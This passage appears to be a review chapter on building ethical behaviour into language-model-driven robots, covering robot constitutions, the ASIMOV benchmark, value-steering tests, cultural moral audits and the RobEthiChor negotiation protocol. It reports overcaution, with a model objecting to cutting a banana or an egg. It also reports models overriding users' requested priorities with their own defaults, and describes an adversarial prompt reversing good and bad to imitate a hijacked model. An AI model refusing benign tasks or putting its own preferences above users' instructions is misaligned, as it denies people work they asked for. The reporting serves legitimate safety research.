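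Another language model calculated both scores. Zhang and colleagues checked the first score by asking 13 people to compare pairs of behaviours, and their judgments largely agreed with it. In a second small study, people who watched the agent guessed its priorities better than chance.

These values belong to the agent, not a user. A designer could replace the persona's weights with a user's, but the seven values would still poorly suit a shared home. Zhang and colleagues dropped universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare, and merged benevolence with rule-following to make stewardship, because the simulated home contained no other people. The resulting values give an agent a reason to tidy a room but no direct reason to let an injured person go first.

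### Giving the model a constitution

Some of the newest robots have no classical planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language model that observes the room, plans the steps of a task, and passes each one to a second model that controls the robot's movements. The first model also talks with people and tracks progress. These robots have no PDDL file to hold a cost or constraint, so the simplest place for an ethical rule is the text of the model's instructions.

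*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of such rules a constitution. A model can compare each proposed instruction with the list and reject any that violates it. This check does the same job as Arkin's ethical governor, but its rules are written in English instead of logical formulas.

People writing a constitution by hand won't think of every hazard in a home or workplace, so Sermanet and colleagues generated rules from pictures. They started with scenes from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote contexts for the new scene, good and bad instructions for each context, and a rule against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

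This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. A program goes through them and keeps a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. A model can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which it gives the wrong result and adding wording to handle it. For example, a robot forbidden to injure humans could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amendment tells it to minimise harm.

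To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered pictures, hospital injury reports and written dilemmas. They asked a model to judge whether each instruction was undesirable and counted how often it agreed with human judges. They also ran the test with a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. This imitates a model that has gone wrong or that an attacker has taken over. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

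| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 84.3%, the average in the last row, makes the constitution look more useful than it would be in everyday operation, where it raised agreement by only about 4 points and did slightly worse than two lines about a good person. Its main advantage appears when the model is told to reverse good and bad. The model can still recognise that an instruction breaks a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, but "be good" gives it no specific rule to check. The comparison with no constitution is also uneven, because that model had no rules and had to answer a vaguer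 question.

The 128 rules total about 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process. A 32-rule version of about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3% and would be more practical.

Even short rules can produce unintended objections. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it classed as a fragile item, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana objection a failure of common sense, but they treat the egg objection as a moral question on which people disagree. They recommend that people review a constitution and adapt it to local laws and culture before using it.

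A constitution of this kind mostly separates acceptable instructions from unacceptable ones. Like a governor, it would let either robot enter the airport elevator without choosing between Alice and Bob. One of the generated rules moves towards live consultation by requiring the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". A robot that followed this rule literally would ask its passenger about every step.

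Later tests show that stronger models still make physical mistakes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, the major models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all had violation rates of at least 30% when they had to consider the robot's physical limits, the laws of physics and what the camera showed all at once. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models as robot planners and still found serious risks. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water.

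Developers are working on these weaknesses. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the planning model Parada describes can stop a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restart it once the area is clear. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. All these tests concern injury and damage, on which people largely agree, so they give little idea of what a model would do when two reasonable values conflict.

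### Choosing between values in the home

A household robot might find water on the hallway floor and a woman crouching against the wall, crying. It could mop the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her. In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) collected 8,707 household scenes of this kind to find out which values models favour and whether a user can change the models' priorities.

Han and colleagues generated the scenes with language models and an image generator. To vary the homes, they started from the characteristics of World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries. For each scene, language models proposed up to 17 actions for the robot, then wrote how the people affected might react to each one. A model used these reactions to identify the value that each action put first. The researchers filtered out implausible scenes and actions, and one of them spent about 30 hours checking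 the remaining pictures. This left 59,612 actions, or about seven per scene.

Researchers tested ten vision-language models used in robotics research. They first gave each model a picture, a description of the robot's task and the possible actions, and asked it to choose the most appropriate action. The models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) and seldom favoured privacy. That could be a problem for people like the nursing-home resident who expected a robot to keep what she told it private.

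Such a bias would matter less if users could correct it, so Han and colleagues told each model which value to put first and checked whether it chose a matching action. They separated cases where the model's own first choice already served that value from cases where it served a different one. The first two rows of this table describe imaginary models, for comparison.

| | Requested value matches the default | Requested value conflicts with the default |
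|---|---|---|
| Always follows the request | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the request and repeats its default | 100% | 0% |
| Chooses at random | about 35% | about 20% |
| The ten models tested | 65% to 80% | 13% to 25% |

Six of the ten models did worse than random choice when the request conflicted with the default. The models did much better when the two matched, but this is weak evidence that they were following the request, since they would often have chosen the same action without it. If a user asked such a robot to put her privacy first, it would do so mainly in cases where it would have respected her privacy anyway.

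One possible explanation is that the models didn't understand which action served which value. Han and colleagues tested this by asking them to name the value behind each action. Models that named it correctly did somewhat better, but they still followed only 16% to 29% of conflicting requests. So misunderstanding explains part of the problem, and the rest seems to come from the models' own preferences outweighing the instruction.

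Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B (trained it further) on 70% of the scenes. Its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18% to 78% on scenes left out of training. However, the same pipeline produced both the training and test scenes, so the model may partly have learned how that pipeline labels actions. On a separate test that used written questions instead of household scenes, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%.

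The ten models were small and open, and those with a stated size had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Small models suit robots because they can run on board and respond quickly. The main comparison includes none of the largest commercial models, which generally follow instructions much better, so we can't assume that they are equally hard to steer. Zhu and colleagues did test such models, but only for physical safety.

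The benchmark also uses language models to simulate how residents would react. Two of the researchers agreed closely with the automatic checks on the value labels, but nobody asked residents whether an action that supposedly respected their privacy would feel that way to them.

### Whom a model helps first

Larger models have their own defaults about whom to help. Ng and Kasneci (2026) found this in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, when they tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They wrote nine cases in which a robot must choose whether to first help more people or fewer, a younger person or an older one, or someone of higher or lower status. In one case, a robot has a single rehabilitation session to offer and must choose between a chief executive and a homeless patient.

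Ng and Kasneci presented each case in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for robots in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They used four prompt styles and repeated every version 100 times per model, for 57,600 decisions in total.

The comparison data came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries tended to favour larger groups, younger people and people of higher status, but to different degrees. For instance, the preference for saving more people was much stronger in the United States than in Japan.

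Ng and Kasneci then checked, for each pair of countries, whether a model favoured a group more often in the country where people favoured it more strongly. A score of +1 would mean that the model always ordered the countries correctly, and −1 that it always reversed them. The overall score was +0.086, so the models' choices had almost no relation to the differences between countries. Mistral Large scored highest at +0.315, and DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below zero.

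The models made the same choice all 100 times in just over half of all combinations of model, case, language and prompt. When the choice was between more people and fewer, GPT-4o usually behaved the same way in all four countries.

The models also differed from each other. In the English cases about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini about 90% of the time. GPT-4o's preference changed between cases. In 9 of the 16 versions of the rehabilitation case, it chose the homeless patient every time, but in 14 of the 16 versions of a case about rebooking tickets, it put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveller every time. Whether a passenger gets help first could therefore depend on which model the robot's manufacturer bought.

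Telling a model which country it was in made no difference on average, and also asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. The only prompt that helped much also described the local tendency and a possible exception. It raised the score to +0.319, a modest result for a prompt that gave the model a strong hint about the answer, but it made the models less accurate about the choice between more people and fewer.

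The audit always listed the larger group, younger person or higher-status person first, so a habit of picking the first option could have affected these scores. That could not explain why two models took opposite sides on status, since both received the options in the same order. A more basic problem is that preferences about who should die in a car crash may not carry over to who should get a tutor or a ticket, which Ng and Kasneci acknowledge they could not test. They also stress that the survey describes what people tend to prefer, and that a robot may have good reason to depart from those preferences, for instance to comply with anti-discrimination law.

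A model that matched every country's average views would still have little information about an individual user's values. Alice may want her robot to give way to the elderly even though most people in her country would help the young first. To act on her view, the robot needs to learn it from her.

### From a user's words to a robot's movements

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles a narrow set of user preferences about how a robot moves. A user can say, for example, that the robot should keep its distance from people in the kitchen. A vision-language model describes the scene, including the room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether anyone is present. A language model then uses the request and this description to write and store a rule in plain English. The user can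 read and change the stored rule.

While the robot is moving, another language model selects the stored rules that fit the current scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, which set the importance of a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A separate controller, trained in advance to drive with any combination of weights, moves the robot. A user's request cannot override the requirements to reach the destination and avoid collisions.

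Sethuraman and colleagues asked 24 people to look at pictures of indoor scenes and describe, in their own words, how a robot should move there. Two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, turned the answers into rules. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the rules an average of 6.1 for GPT-4o and 6.4 for Mistral Large, and the models' explanations 5.3 and 5.9. The ratings show that people recognised their wishes in the written rules, but not that they would have liked the resulting behaviour, because no robot acted on the models' output during the study.

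In a separate test, Sethuraman and colleagues compared the models' weights with their own hand-set weights for 27 scenes. Mistral Large was off by 0.10 on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.44, nearly half the scale. A model can therefore turn a well-worded rule into the wrong weight, much as a good rule in Principles2Plan can become faulty code.

They also ran the system on a Toyota robot in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each setting. When asked to stay away from people, the robot kept an average of 1.25 metres from them in the office, up from 1.01, and 2.01 metres in the kitchen, up from 1.42. But preferences also had side effects. Asking for an efficient route in the kitchen shortened the path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres but lowered the robot's average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds the trip would take more than twice as long, which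 is probably not what most people mean by an efficient route.

The three language-model stages together took about 19 seconds. The robot keeps moving under its old weights during that time, so the delay is tolerable for a standing preference but too long when a user asks the robot to get out of the way immediately.

The design could support both senses of consulting the user, because the stored rules work like a profile and a user can also correct the robot during a task. The 24 participants only stated their preferences in advance, from pictures. Those preferences concerned how the robot should move around a room, and none required participants to give something up for another person.

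When a new request contradicts a stored rule, the language model deletes the old rule and writes a new one. Sethuraman and colleagues think it may be better to ask the user first. In a shared home, it would be unclear which user to ask. Each rule records the room, the lighting and the objects nearby, but not who made the request. If one resident wanted the robot to hurry and another wanted it to go slowly, it would follow whoever spoke last.

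## Robots that negotiate with each other over their users' ethical profiles

The order in which two people speak reveals little about whose need is greater, so following whoever spoke last is a poor way to settle a conflict between them. In RobEthiChor, the system behind the airport example, each robot serves one person and uses that person's values to compare both people's circumstances. When two robots need something that only one can use at a time, such as an elevator, a narrow corridor or a charging station, they exchange offers until one gives way or both run out of offers.

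Memon, Scoccia and colleagues sketched the idea in 2023, using two self-driving cars that compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital while both passengers have an emergency. In that version, a profile was a list of ethical principles ranked by importance. They did not specify how a car should use the list. It could protect the most important principles first, much like the lexicographic orders described earlier, or protect as many principles as possible.

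Memon and colleagues built RobEthiChor and tested it on physical robots. It replaces the ordered list with grades that the robots add up, so it works more like the planners that add up costs and shares some of their weaknesses.

### What each robot knows about its user

A robot starts with two kinds of information, the context and the user status. The context lists facts about the surroundings and the trip. For Alice, the injured athlete, these include that she is at the airport and that her flight leaves from gate 11 at 20:30. The user status lists conditions that are true or false of her now, such as "injured" (true) and "elderly" (false).

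Her values come from the graded dispositions in her ethical profile, where a higher grade means a stronger readiness to favour people with that condition. Memon and colleagues give Alice these grades:

| Give precedence to | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| injured people | 3 | 4 |
| people in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| people travelling with a pet | 2 | not applicable |
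| people with serious medical conditions | not applicable | 3 |

A condition in someone's status activates the matching disposition. The ethical implication of a task is the set of dispositions that the task affects, given the status of the person it would serve. Bob, for example, is elderly and about to miss his flight, so the ethical implication of his taking the elevator contains "give precedence to elderly people" and "give precedence to people in an emergency".

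The ethical impact of the task is the sum of the grades for those dispositions:

$$I(t, C, S) = \sum_{d \,\in\, E(t, C, S)} \pm\,\mathrm{rank}(d, C)$$

Here $t$ is the task, $C$ is the context, $S$ is the person's status, $E(t, C, S)$ is the ethical implication, and $\mathrm{rank}(d, C)$ is the grade for disposition $d$ in that context. Each grade takes the sign of the task's effect on the disposition. In the elevator example all the grades are positive, so letting Bob go first has an impact of 2 + 5 = 7 under Alice's profile.

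Alice's profile has no separate entry for herself, so her grade of 3 for injured people applies to her own injury as well as a stranger's. Reichert and colleagues, who use the same kind of profile, see this as a way to keep the robot from simply favouring its own user. But it also leaves Alice no direct way to say that injured people should go first while not insisting on it for herself, which is a common form of modesty. To get that result, she would have to leave "injured" unticked.

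Each condition is also either met or not met. A passenger whose gate closes in two minutes and one whose gate closes in twenty might both count as being in an emergency, and would then get the same 5 points from Alice's profile.

### How the robots exchange offers

An offer names the contested task and discloses some of the sender's conditions. The opening offer discloses one condition and each later offer adds another, starting with those the sender's user grades highest. Memon and colleagues call this a minimalist strategy because it is meant to disclose only what the negotiation requires. Each robot keeps its user's profile private, so the sender cannot predict how the other robot will score an offer.

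The robot that receives an offer calculates

$$U = I(\text{offer}) - I(\text{own user})$$

It uses its own user's grades for both terms. The term for the offer includes only the conditions disclosed so far, while the term for its own user includes every condition that applies. The robot then does one of four things:

- It accepts if $U$ is greater than zero, and the sender's user goes first.
- If $U$ is zero or less, it rejects the offer and replies with its own next offer.
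- If it has nothing left to disclose, it replies with an empty offer so that the other robot can continue.
- If it has nothing left to disclose and has just received an empty offer, it ends the negotiation without agreement.

This is an alternating-offer protocol, since the robots take turns proposing and responding. At the elevator, Bob's robot goes first. The worked example doesn't include Bob's grades, so the second row below takes them from a version of Bob that Memon and colleagues used in their tests. That Bob grades elderly people 4, people in an emergency 3 and injured people 1.

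| Offer | Profile used | Score of offer | Score of receiver's own user | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is elderly | Alice's | 2 | 3 | reject |
| Alice is injured | Bob's | 1 | 7 | reject |
| Bob is elderly and in an emergency | Alice's | 7 | 3 | accept |

Bob takes the elevator, and Alice's robot waits for it to return or looks for another one. (At one point Memon and colleagues also count flight anxiety among Alice's conditions, which raises her own score to 4. Bob's 7 still exceeds it.)

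Bob's robot could have succeeded at once, without disclosing his age, if it had cited the emergency first, because 5 is more than 3. But it had no way of knowing Alice's grades.

In the story that accompanies the example, Bob's robot learns about the emergency by monitoring his flight and detecting a gate change. Information about users can therefore change during the trip without anyone asking them. The robots still negotiate from their users' profiles, because neither passenger takes part.

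### What the exchange can decide

RobEthiChor's robots cannot make the compromises that people often look for when they negotiate. They could not agree, for example, that Bob gets the elevator if his robot carries Alice's bag, or if Alice goes first at the next elevator. With each new offer, a robot repeats its request and adds another reason.

The order of the offers therefore matters less than one might expect. As long as every grade counts as positive, disclosing another condition can raise an offer's score but never lower it. A robot will eventually accept, unless the other robot accepts first, if its user's profile gives the other person's full list of conditions a higher total than its own user's. This leaves four possibilities:

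| | Bob's profile favours Alice | Bob's profile does not favour Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's profile favours Bob** | The robot that first receives a good enough offer gives way | Bob goes first |
| **Alice's profile does not favour Bob** | Alice goes first | No agreement |

In the top left cell, each robot would accept the other's opening offer, so the one that happens to open gets the elevator. This is harmless because both users would be content to wait, but it means chance can decide the outcome.

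Comparing totals within each profile means the robots don't have to decide whether Alice's 5 means the same as Bob's 5, which would be hard because people use rating scales differently. Bob also can't gain an advantage by giving his own conditions high grades, because Alice's robot scores his offers with her grades. High grades would only make his own robot less willing to compromise. He might gain an advantage by exaggerating the conditions themselves, however, because Alice's robot relies on what Bob's robot discloses.

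Memon and colleagues call the calculation utilitarian because it compares the consequences of a choice numerically, but this is a loose use of the term. A utilitarian would estimate how much each passenger stands to gain or lose, including how long Alice would have to wait and how likely Bob is to miss his flight. RobEthiChor instead adds up how strongly one user wishes to favour certain kinds of people. The result may be closer to what the user wants, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

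### When the robots fail to agree

If neither robot gives way, both apply a fallback rule, such as first come, first served. The robot that arrived first then takes the elevator, and the other waits, finds another elevator or plans a route that doesn't need one. The robots' ordinary software can override the negotiation at any stage, for example in an emergency or because of the airport's priorities.

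The fallback rule applies when neither user's profile favours the other person. Sometimes the profiles produce a tie. If Alice and another passenger are both injured and have no other relevant conditions, each robot scores them equally and rejects every offer. First come, first served seems fair in that case. In other cases, each profile gives its own user the stronger claim. A principled answer would be most useful in these conflicts, but RobEthiChor settles them with a rule that the designer chose and that ignores both users' values. A different designer might prefer to ask the passengers, flip a coin, or favour whoever would lose more by waiting.

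A failed negotiation also reduces the users' privacy. A robot ends the negotiation only when neither side has anything left to disclose, so by then each has disclosed every condition its user agreed to share. The minimalist strategy therefore protects a passenger's information only if one robot concedes early.

Memon and colleagues also reduce this risk by letting users withhold any condition and by having the robots delete the exchanged offers after the negotiation. They treat security as outside their scope, but suggest cryptographic methods that could let two robots compare scores without revealing the underlying information. Such methods would suit this design well because, except in the "after you" cases, the outcome depends only on which total is higher in each profile.

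### A layer on top of the robot's controller

Memon and colleagues designed RobEthiChor as an extra layer that engineers can add to a robot's existing controller, following the ethical layers of Vanderelst and Winfield and of Bremner's team. It has four parts:

- The **mission controller** is the robot's ordinary software for carrying out tasks, with a connection to the new layer.
- The **context manager** keeps track of the surroundings and the user's status.
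- The **ethics manager** stores the user's profile and selects the grades that fit the current context.
- The **negotiation manager** prepares offers, scores the ones it receives and exchanges messages with the other robot.

Suppose Alice's robot is taking her to her gate. The mission controller runs as usual until the robot's sensors detect that another robot needs the same elevator. It then sends the contested task to the negotiation manager. The negotiation manager already has the airport grades that the ethics manager selected, and it gets Alice's conditions from the context manager. After the negotiation, it returns one of three results: winner, loser or no agreement. The mission controller decides what to do with the result, so the layer doesn't move the robot directly.

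This arrangement makes the layer easy to add. Memon and colleagues implemented it for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software tools that lets a robot's components exchange messages. Engineers can connect the layer to any ROS controller that breaks goals into tasks and actions. The robot stops waiting for a message after a set time, so a lost connection does not leave it stuck at the elevator door.

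The ethical layers that inspired RobEthiChor checked a robot's proposed behaviour for danger. RobEthiChor's own layer has a narrower role and acts only when two robots contend for a resource. The ordinary controller is responsible for keeping Alice's robot from driving too close to someone on crutches.

The layer also needs information about which dispositions each task affects. For familiar tasks such as taking an elevator, designers can specify this in advance. For new kinds of tasks that a planner produces, Memon and colleagues propose predicting the ethical implications by simulation, as the consequence engines do. This would be harder than predicting a collision, because a simulator can show that the robot will block a doorway, but someone still has to connect a blocked doorway with a disposition in Alice's profile.

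### Tests with ten invented users

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots used for research and teaching. The users were ten invented personas rather than real passengers, each with a written description of their character, needs and circumstances. The researchers drew up 17 dispositions and 27 conditions, then gave each persona a status and a set of grades for an airport and for a hospital.

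Ten personas make 45 pairs. The robots negotiated four times for each pair in each context, or 180 runs at the airport and 180 at the hospital.

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs that ended without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |
| Runs completed in under 0.8 seconds | 83.9% | 91.1% |

A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than a second. The robots took four to nine rounds to finish. Each pair of personas got the same result in all four runs in a given context, regardless of which robot served which persona or which one made the first offer. The result differed between the hospital and the airport for 16 of the 45 pairs.

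One of those 16 pairs was a more detailed version of Alice and Bob. Alice is pregnant and injured, needs prenatal care, and finds crowds stressful. Bob has age-related health problems, is rushing to his flight, and is not a native speaker of the local language. At the hospital, both are also in emotional distress, and Bob is injured too.

Memon and colleagues published the grades for these two personas, so readers can reconstruct the scores. The figures below assume that each condition activates the disposition that most obviously matches it, such as "general medical needs" for prenatal care.

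| Context | Profile used | Total for Alice | Total for Bob | Gives way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Alice's | 13 | 10 | no |
| Airport | Bob's | 9 | 14 | no |
| Hospital | Alice's | 17 | 16 | no |
| Hospital | Bob's | 14 | 13 | yes |

The totals fit the published results. At the airport the robots reached no agreement, and at the hospital Bob's robot gave way.

But the hospital result depends on a single point. If Bob had graded non-native speakers 3 instead of 2, his total would have been 14, and the fallback rule would have settled the tie. People filling in a questionnaire probably couldn't explain why a disposition deserves a 2 and not a 3, and probably wouldn't expect the difference to decide who goes first down a hospital corridor.

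The explanation of the result is also questionable. Memon and colleagues say that Alice won because Bob is disposed to favour people who are injured or have medical needs. But in the reconstruction, both of them are injured, have medical needs and are in distress, which adds the same 10 points to each total. Bob's profile gives Alice 3 more points for being pregnant and 1 for her stress in crowds, while Bob gets 1 for being elderly and 2 for being a non-native speaker. Telling Bob that he is waiting because he cares about injured people would therefore not explain why Alice goes first.

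To win the corridor, Alice's robot also had to disclose all five of her conditions, including her pregnancy, emotional distress and discomfort in crowds. Leaving out even the least important one would have produced a tie.

### Longer lists of conditions

The personas had at most eight conditions each. To test the system with more, Memon and colleagues randomly generated users with profiles of 25 to 300 dispositions and with 10% to 100% of the matching conditions true. The table gives average negotiation times in seconds when the software ran on the robots' own small computers.

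| Dispositions in profile | 10% true | 25% true | 50% true | 100% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2.69 | 6.27 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.74 | 5.27 | 11.5 |

Negotiation time depends on how many conditions apply, rather than on the length of the profile. With 25 true conditions, the negotiation took just under 3 seconds whether the profile had 25, 50 or 100 dispositions. Each extra condition can add another round, and each round requires the robots to send messages over the network. The arithmetic takes almost no time. The negotiation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

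Running the negotiation software on an external computer roughly halved the times, reducing the longest average in the table from 11.5 to 6.25 seconds. Memon and colleagues suggest that robots could also disclose several conditions per round, or disclose everything when a deadline approaches. Either change would save time but reduce the privacy that gradual disclosure is meant to protect.

These delays should not matter much in practice. Users are unlikely to tick 100 conditions in an app, and some of the random users had impossible combinations, such as being both a child and elderly. With lists as short as the personas', a robot can finish negotiating before its passenger notices the conflict.

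However, the tests involved only two robots at a time. Five robots might need a busy elevator at once, along with people who have no robot to make offers for them. Memon and colleagues leave negotiations among more than two parties to future work. Autili and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RobEthiChor, still listed such negotiations as an open challenge in 2026.

### What the matching outcomes show

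Before analysing the results, Memon and colleagues worked out by hand which persona should win each negotiation, or whether the robots should fail to agree. One researcher did this and another checked the answers independently. The robots' results matched these answers in every run.

The 360 runs are good evidence that the software works as designed. The robots selected the right grades for each context, scored the offers correctly, and kept their messages synchronized over a wireless network. The runs cover 90 different cases, each repeated four times. Since nothing in the negotiation rule is random, the repetitions mainly test the reliability of the robots and the network.

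The match is much weaker evidence that the outcomes were ethically right, or even that the users would have wanted them, because the researchers derived the expected outcomes from the same profiles and statuses they gave the robots. If they had built robots that always favoured the person with the lower total, and derived the expected outcomes by that rule, the match would also have been perfect. A more informative test would be to describe each case to people who had not seen the grades, ask them who should go first, and compare their answers with the robots'. Anderson and Anderson's comparison with ethicists came closer to this, though it had its own problems.

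The agreement rates need similar caution. An agreement means that at least one profile favoured the other user, so a rate of 77.8% mostly reflects how generous the researchers made their personas. Real passengers who are tired and afraid of missing a flight might grade their own conditions higher, which would produce fewer agreements. Memon and colleagues also acknowledge that their coarse scale of 1 to 5 leaves little difference between offers, which may have reduced the number of agreements.

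They also acknowledge the largest gap, the lack of ethical profiles from real users. Without these profiles, they could not evaluate whether people would accept the system or what its social effects would be. They describe the tests as preparation for planned experiments with people.

Those experiments would have to examine the profiles as well as the robots. Autili and colleagues write that ethical preferences are "rarely fully known, precisely specified, or stable", but RobEthiChor needs an exact number for every disposition. Reichert and colleagues again used ten fictional users in their 2026 follow-up, and they expect that studies with real users could reveal mismatches between the preferences people state and what they experience. For example, Alice may sincerely give a 5 to people in an emergency and still feel wronged when her robot lets a stranger go first at the elevator.

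## One robot deciding between several users

A passenger who gives way at the elevator loses a few minutes but keeps her robot. She can lose much more if a second person wants the robot itself. Reichert and colleagues study a case in which a robot in a mall is guiding Alice and a small child to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, asks it to take him to a pharmacy. The robot can help with only one request at a time.

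The proposed solution is "self-negotiation", in which the robot negotiates on behalf of both people. It makes an offer for one person, scores it with the other person's ethical profile, and then swaps roles. Alice and Bob supply only their profiles and current conditions, so this is profile-based negotiation, even though both are standing next to the robot.

### Choosing between goals

RobEthiChor's robots keep their goals even when they lose a negotiation, but an interrupted robot must choose between two goals. If Bob wins, the robot leaves Alice and the child partway to the bathroom. Reichert and colleagues assume the robot can drop any task at any moment. They recognise that a real robot would need to know which tasks it must finish or undo before switching, since it could not, for example, drive away from someone leaning on it.

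The scores also don't reflect how far the robot has got. Alice's claim scores the same whether the bathroom is 200 metres away or 5. Reichert and colleagues suggest giving the interrupting user a small handicap when the robot has nearly finished its current job. They also suggest that the robot could call another robot for whoever loses. Where a second robot is free, this would probably help more than better scoring, because the losing user would then have only a short wait.

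A single robot also needs both people's data, whereas in RobEthiChor neither robot sees the other user's profile. When Bob interrupts, the single robot starts a second set of software components to hold his profile and conditions. After the decision, it shuts down the loser's components and deletes their data. It deletes the winner's data at the end of the job. This limits how long the robot keeps the information, but it still briefly holds the moral preferences and health details of two strangers at once.

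### How the robot bargains with itself

The offers and their scores work as in RobEthiChor. The utility $U$ of an offer is its total in the receiver's profile minus the total for all the receiver's own conditions. For the sender's offer number $i$, and a receiver with $n$ conditions to disclose, the robot follows this rule:

- accept if $U > 0$;
- reject and make a counter-offer if $U \le 0$ and $i < n$;
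- quit otherwise.

If the robot quits, it applies a fallback rule. The interrupting user always makes the first offer.

Reichert and colleagues give Alice and Bob these grades:

| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
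| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Alice has a small child with her and is in a hurry, so her own conditions score 4 + 3 = 7 in her profile. Bob's only condition is that he is elderly, which scores 4 in his profile.

| Offer | Profile used | Score of offer | Score of receiver's own conditions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is elderly | Alice's | 2 | 7 | reject |
| Alice has a small child | Bob's | 5 | 4 | accept |

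The robot continues to the bathroom. It mentions the child first if it follows RobEthiChor's practice of starting with the condition its user grades highest. Alice's urgency never appears in an offer.

Disclosing conditions one by one does little for privacy when a single robot decides for both users. The robot already knows that Alice is in a hurry, because it used that fact to calculate her total of 7, and Bob never sees the offers. With two robots, holding back a condition would keep it from the other machine. Reichert and colleagues also defend the step-by-step procedure as easier to explain than a single calculation over complete lists. If Bob asked why he had to wait, the robot could mention the child, whom he can see, and say nothing about Alice's other conditions. But it could give the same short reason after comparing the totals. Alice's total is higher under both profiles, 7 to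 2 under hers and 8 to 4 under Bob's.

### Who ends up with the robot

In most cases, the totals determine the robot's choice. In the table below, Bob interrupts Alice, the robot considers everyone's full list of conditions if necessary, and the fallback is first come, first served.

| | Bob's profile favours Alice | Bob's profile does not favour Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's profile favours Bob** | Whoever needs to disclose fewer conditions gets the robot; if they need the same number, Bob gets it | Bob gets the robot |
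| **Alice's profile does not favour Bob** | Alice keeps the robot | Alice keeps the robot under the fallback rule |

The top left cell can produce odd results. Suppose that Alice's only condition is the small child and Bob's is a health condition. With the grades above, Bob scores 5 and Alice 4 under Alice's profile, while Alice scores 5 and Bob 3 under Bob's, so each would let the other go first. Yet if either interrupts the other, the interrupter's opening offer succeeds, and the robot abandons the person it is helping for someone who would have been content to wait. The robot would do better to finish what it had started, and since it holds both profiles, it could recognise such cases before making any offer.

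Reichert and colleagues nevertheless report that every pair of users in their tests got the same outcome whichever of them interrupted. Under the published rule, this can be true only if their fictional users included no pair like the one above. The finding also depends on what counts as an outcome. Memon and colleagues likewise reported that order made no difference in RobEthiChor, but they counted "no agreement" in both orders as the same result, and 22% to 27% of their runs ended without agreement. When negotiation fails, the user who already had the robot keeps it on a first come, first served basis, so the order decides who gets help even though the negotiation result is the same.

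The bottom row shows how strong the current user's position is. Alice can lose the robot only if her own profile favours Bob. Bob's profile matters only in that case, and then it can only prevent him from getting the robot. In effect, the robot checks whether Alice would give way according to her stated values. This may be reasonable, since many people would object to losing a service halfway through without their agreement, but it makes the procedure much less of a negotiation than it appears.

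The scoring also rewards a user for giving low grades to other people's conditions. If Alice gave 5 to having small children and 1 to every other condition, her own conditions would score 6, while a man who was elderly, disabled, ill and anxious in crowds would score 4. The robot applies her grades to everyone alike, but this protects against self-serving grades only if she chooses them without thinking about which conditions she has.

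### The simulation

Reichert and colleagues tested the system on a laptop with a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. They placed it in front of two rooms, one for each request, so that its movements showed whom it had chosen. They invented ten users, each with grades for six dispositions and up to ten possible conditions. The ten users formed 45 pairs, and either user in a pair could interrupt the other, which gave 90 cases. In all 90, the robot's decision matched the outcome the researchers had worked out by hand.

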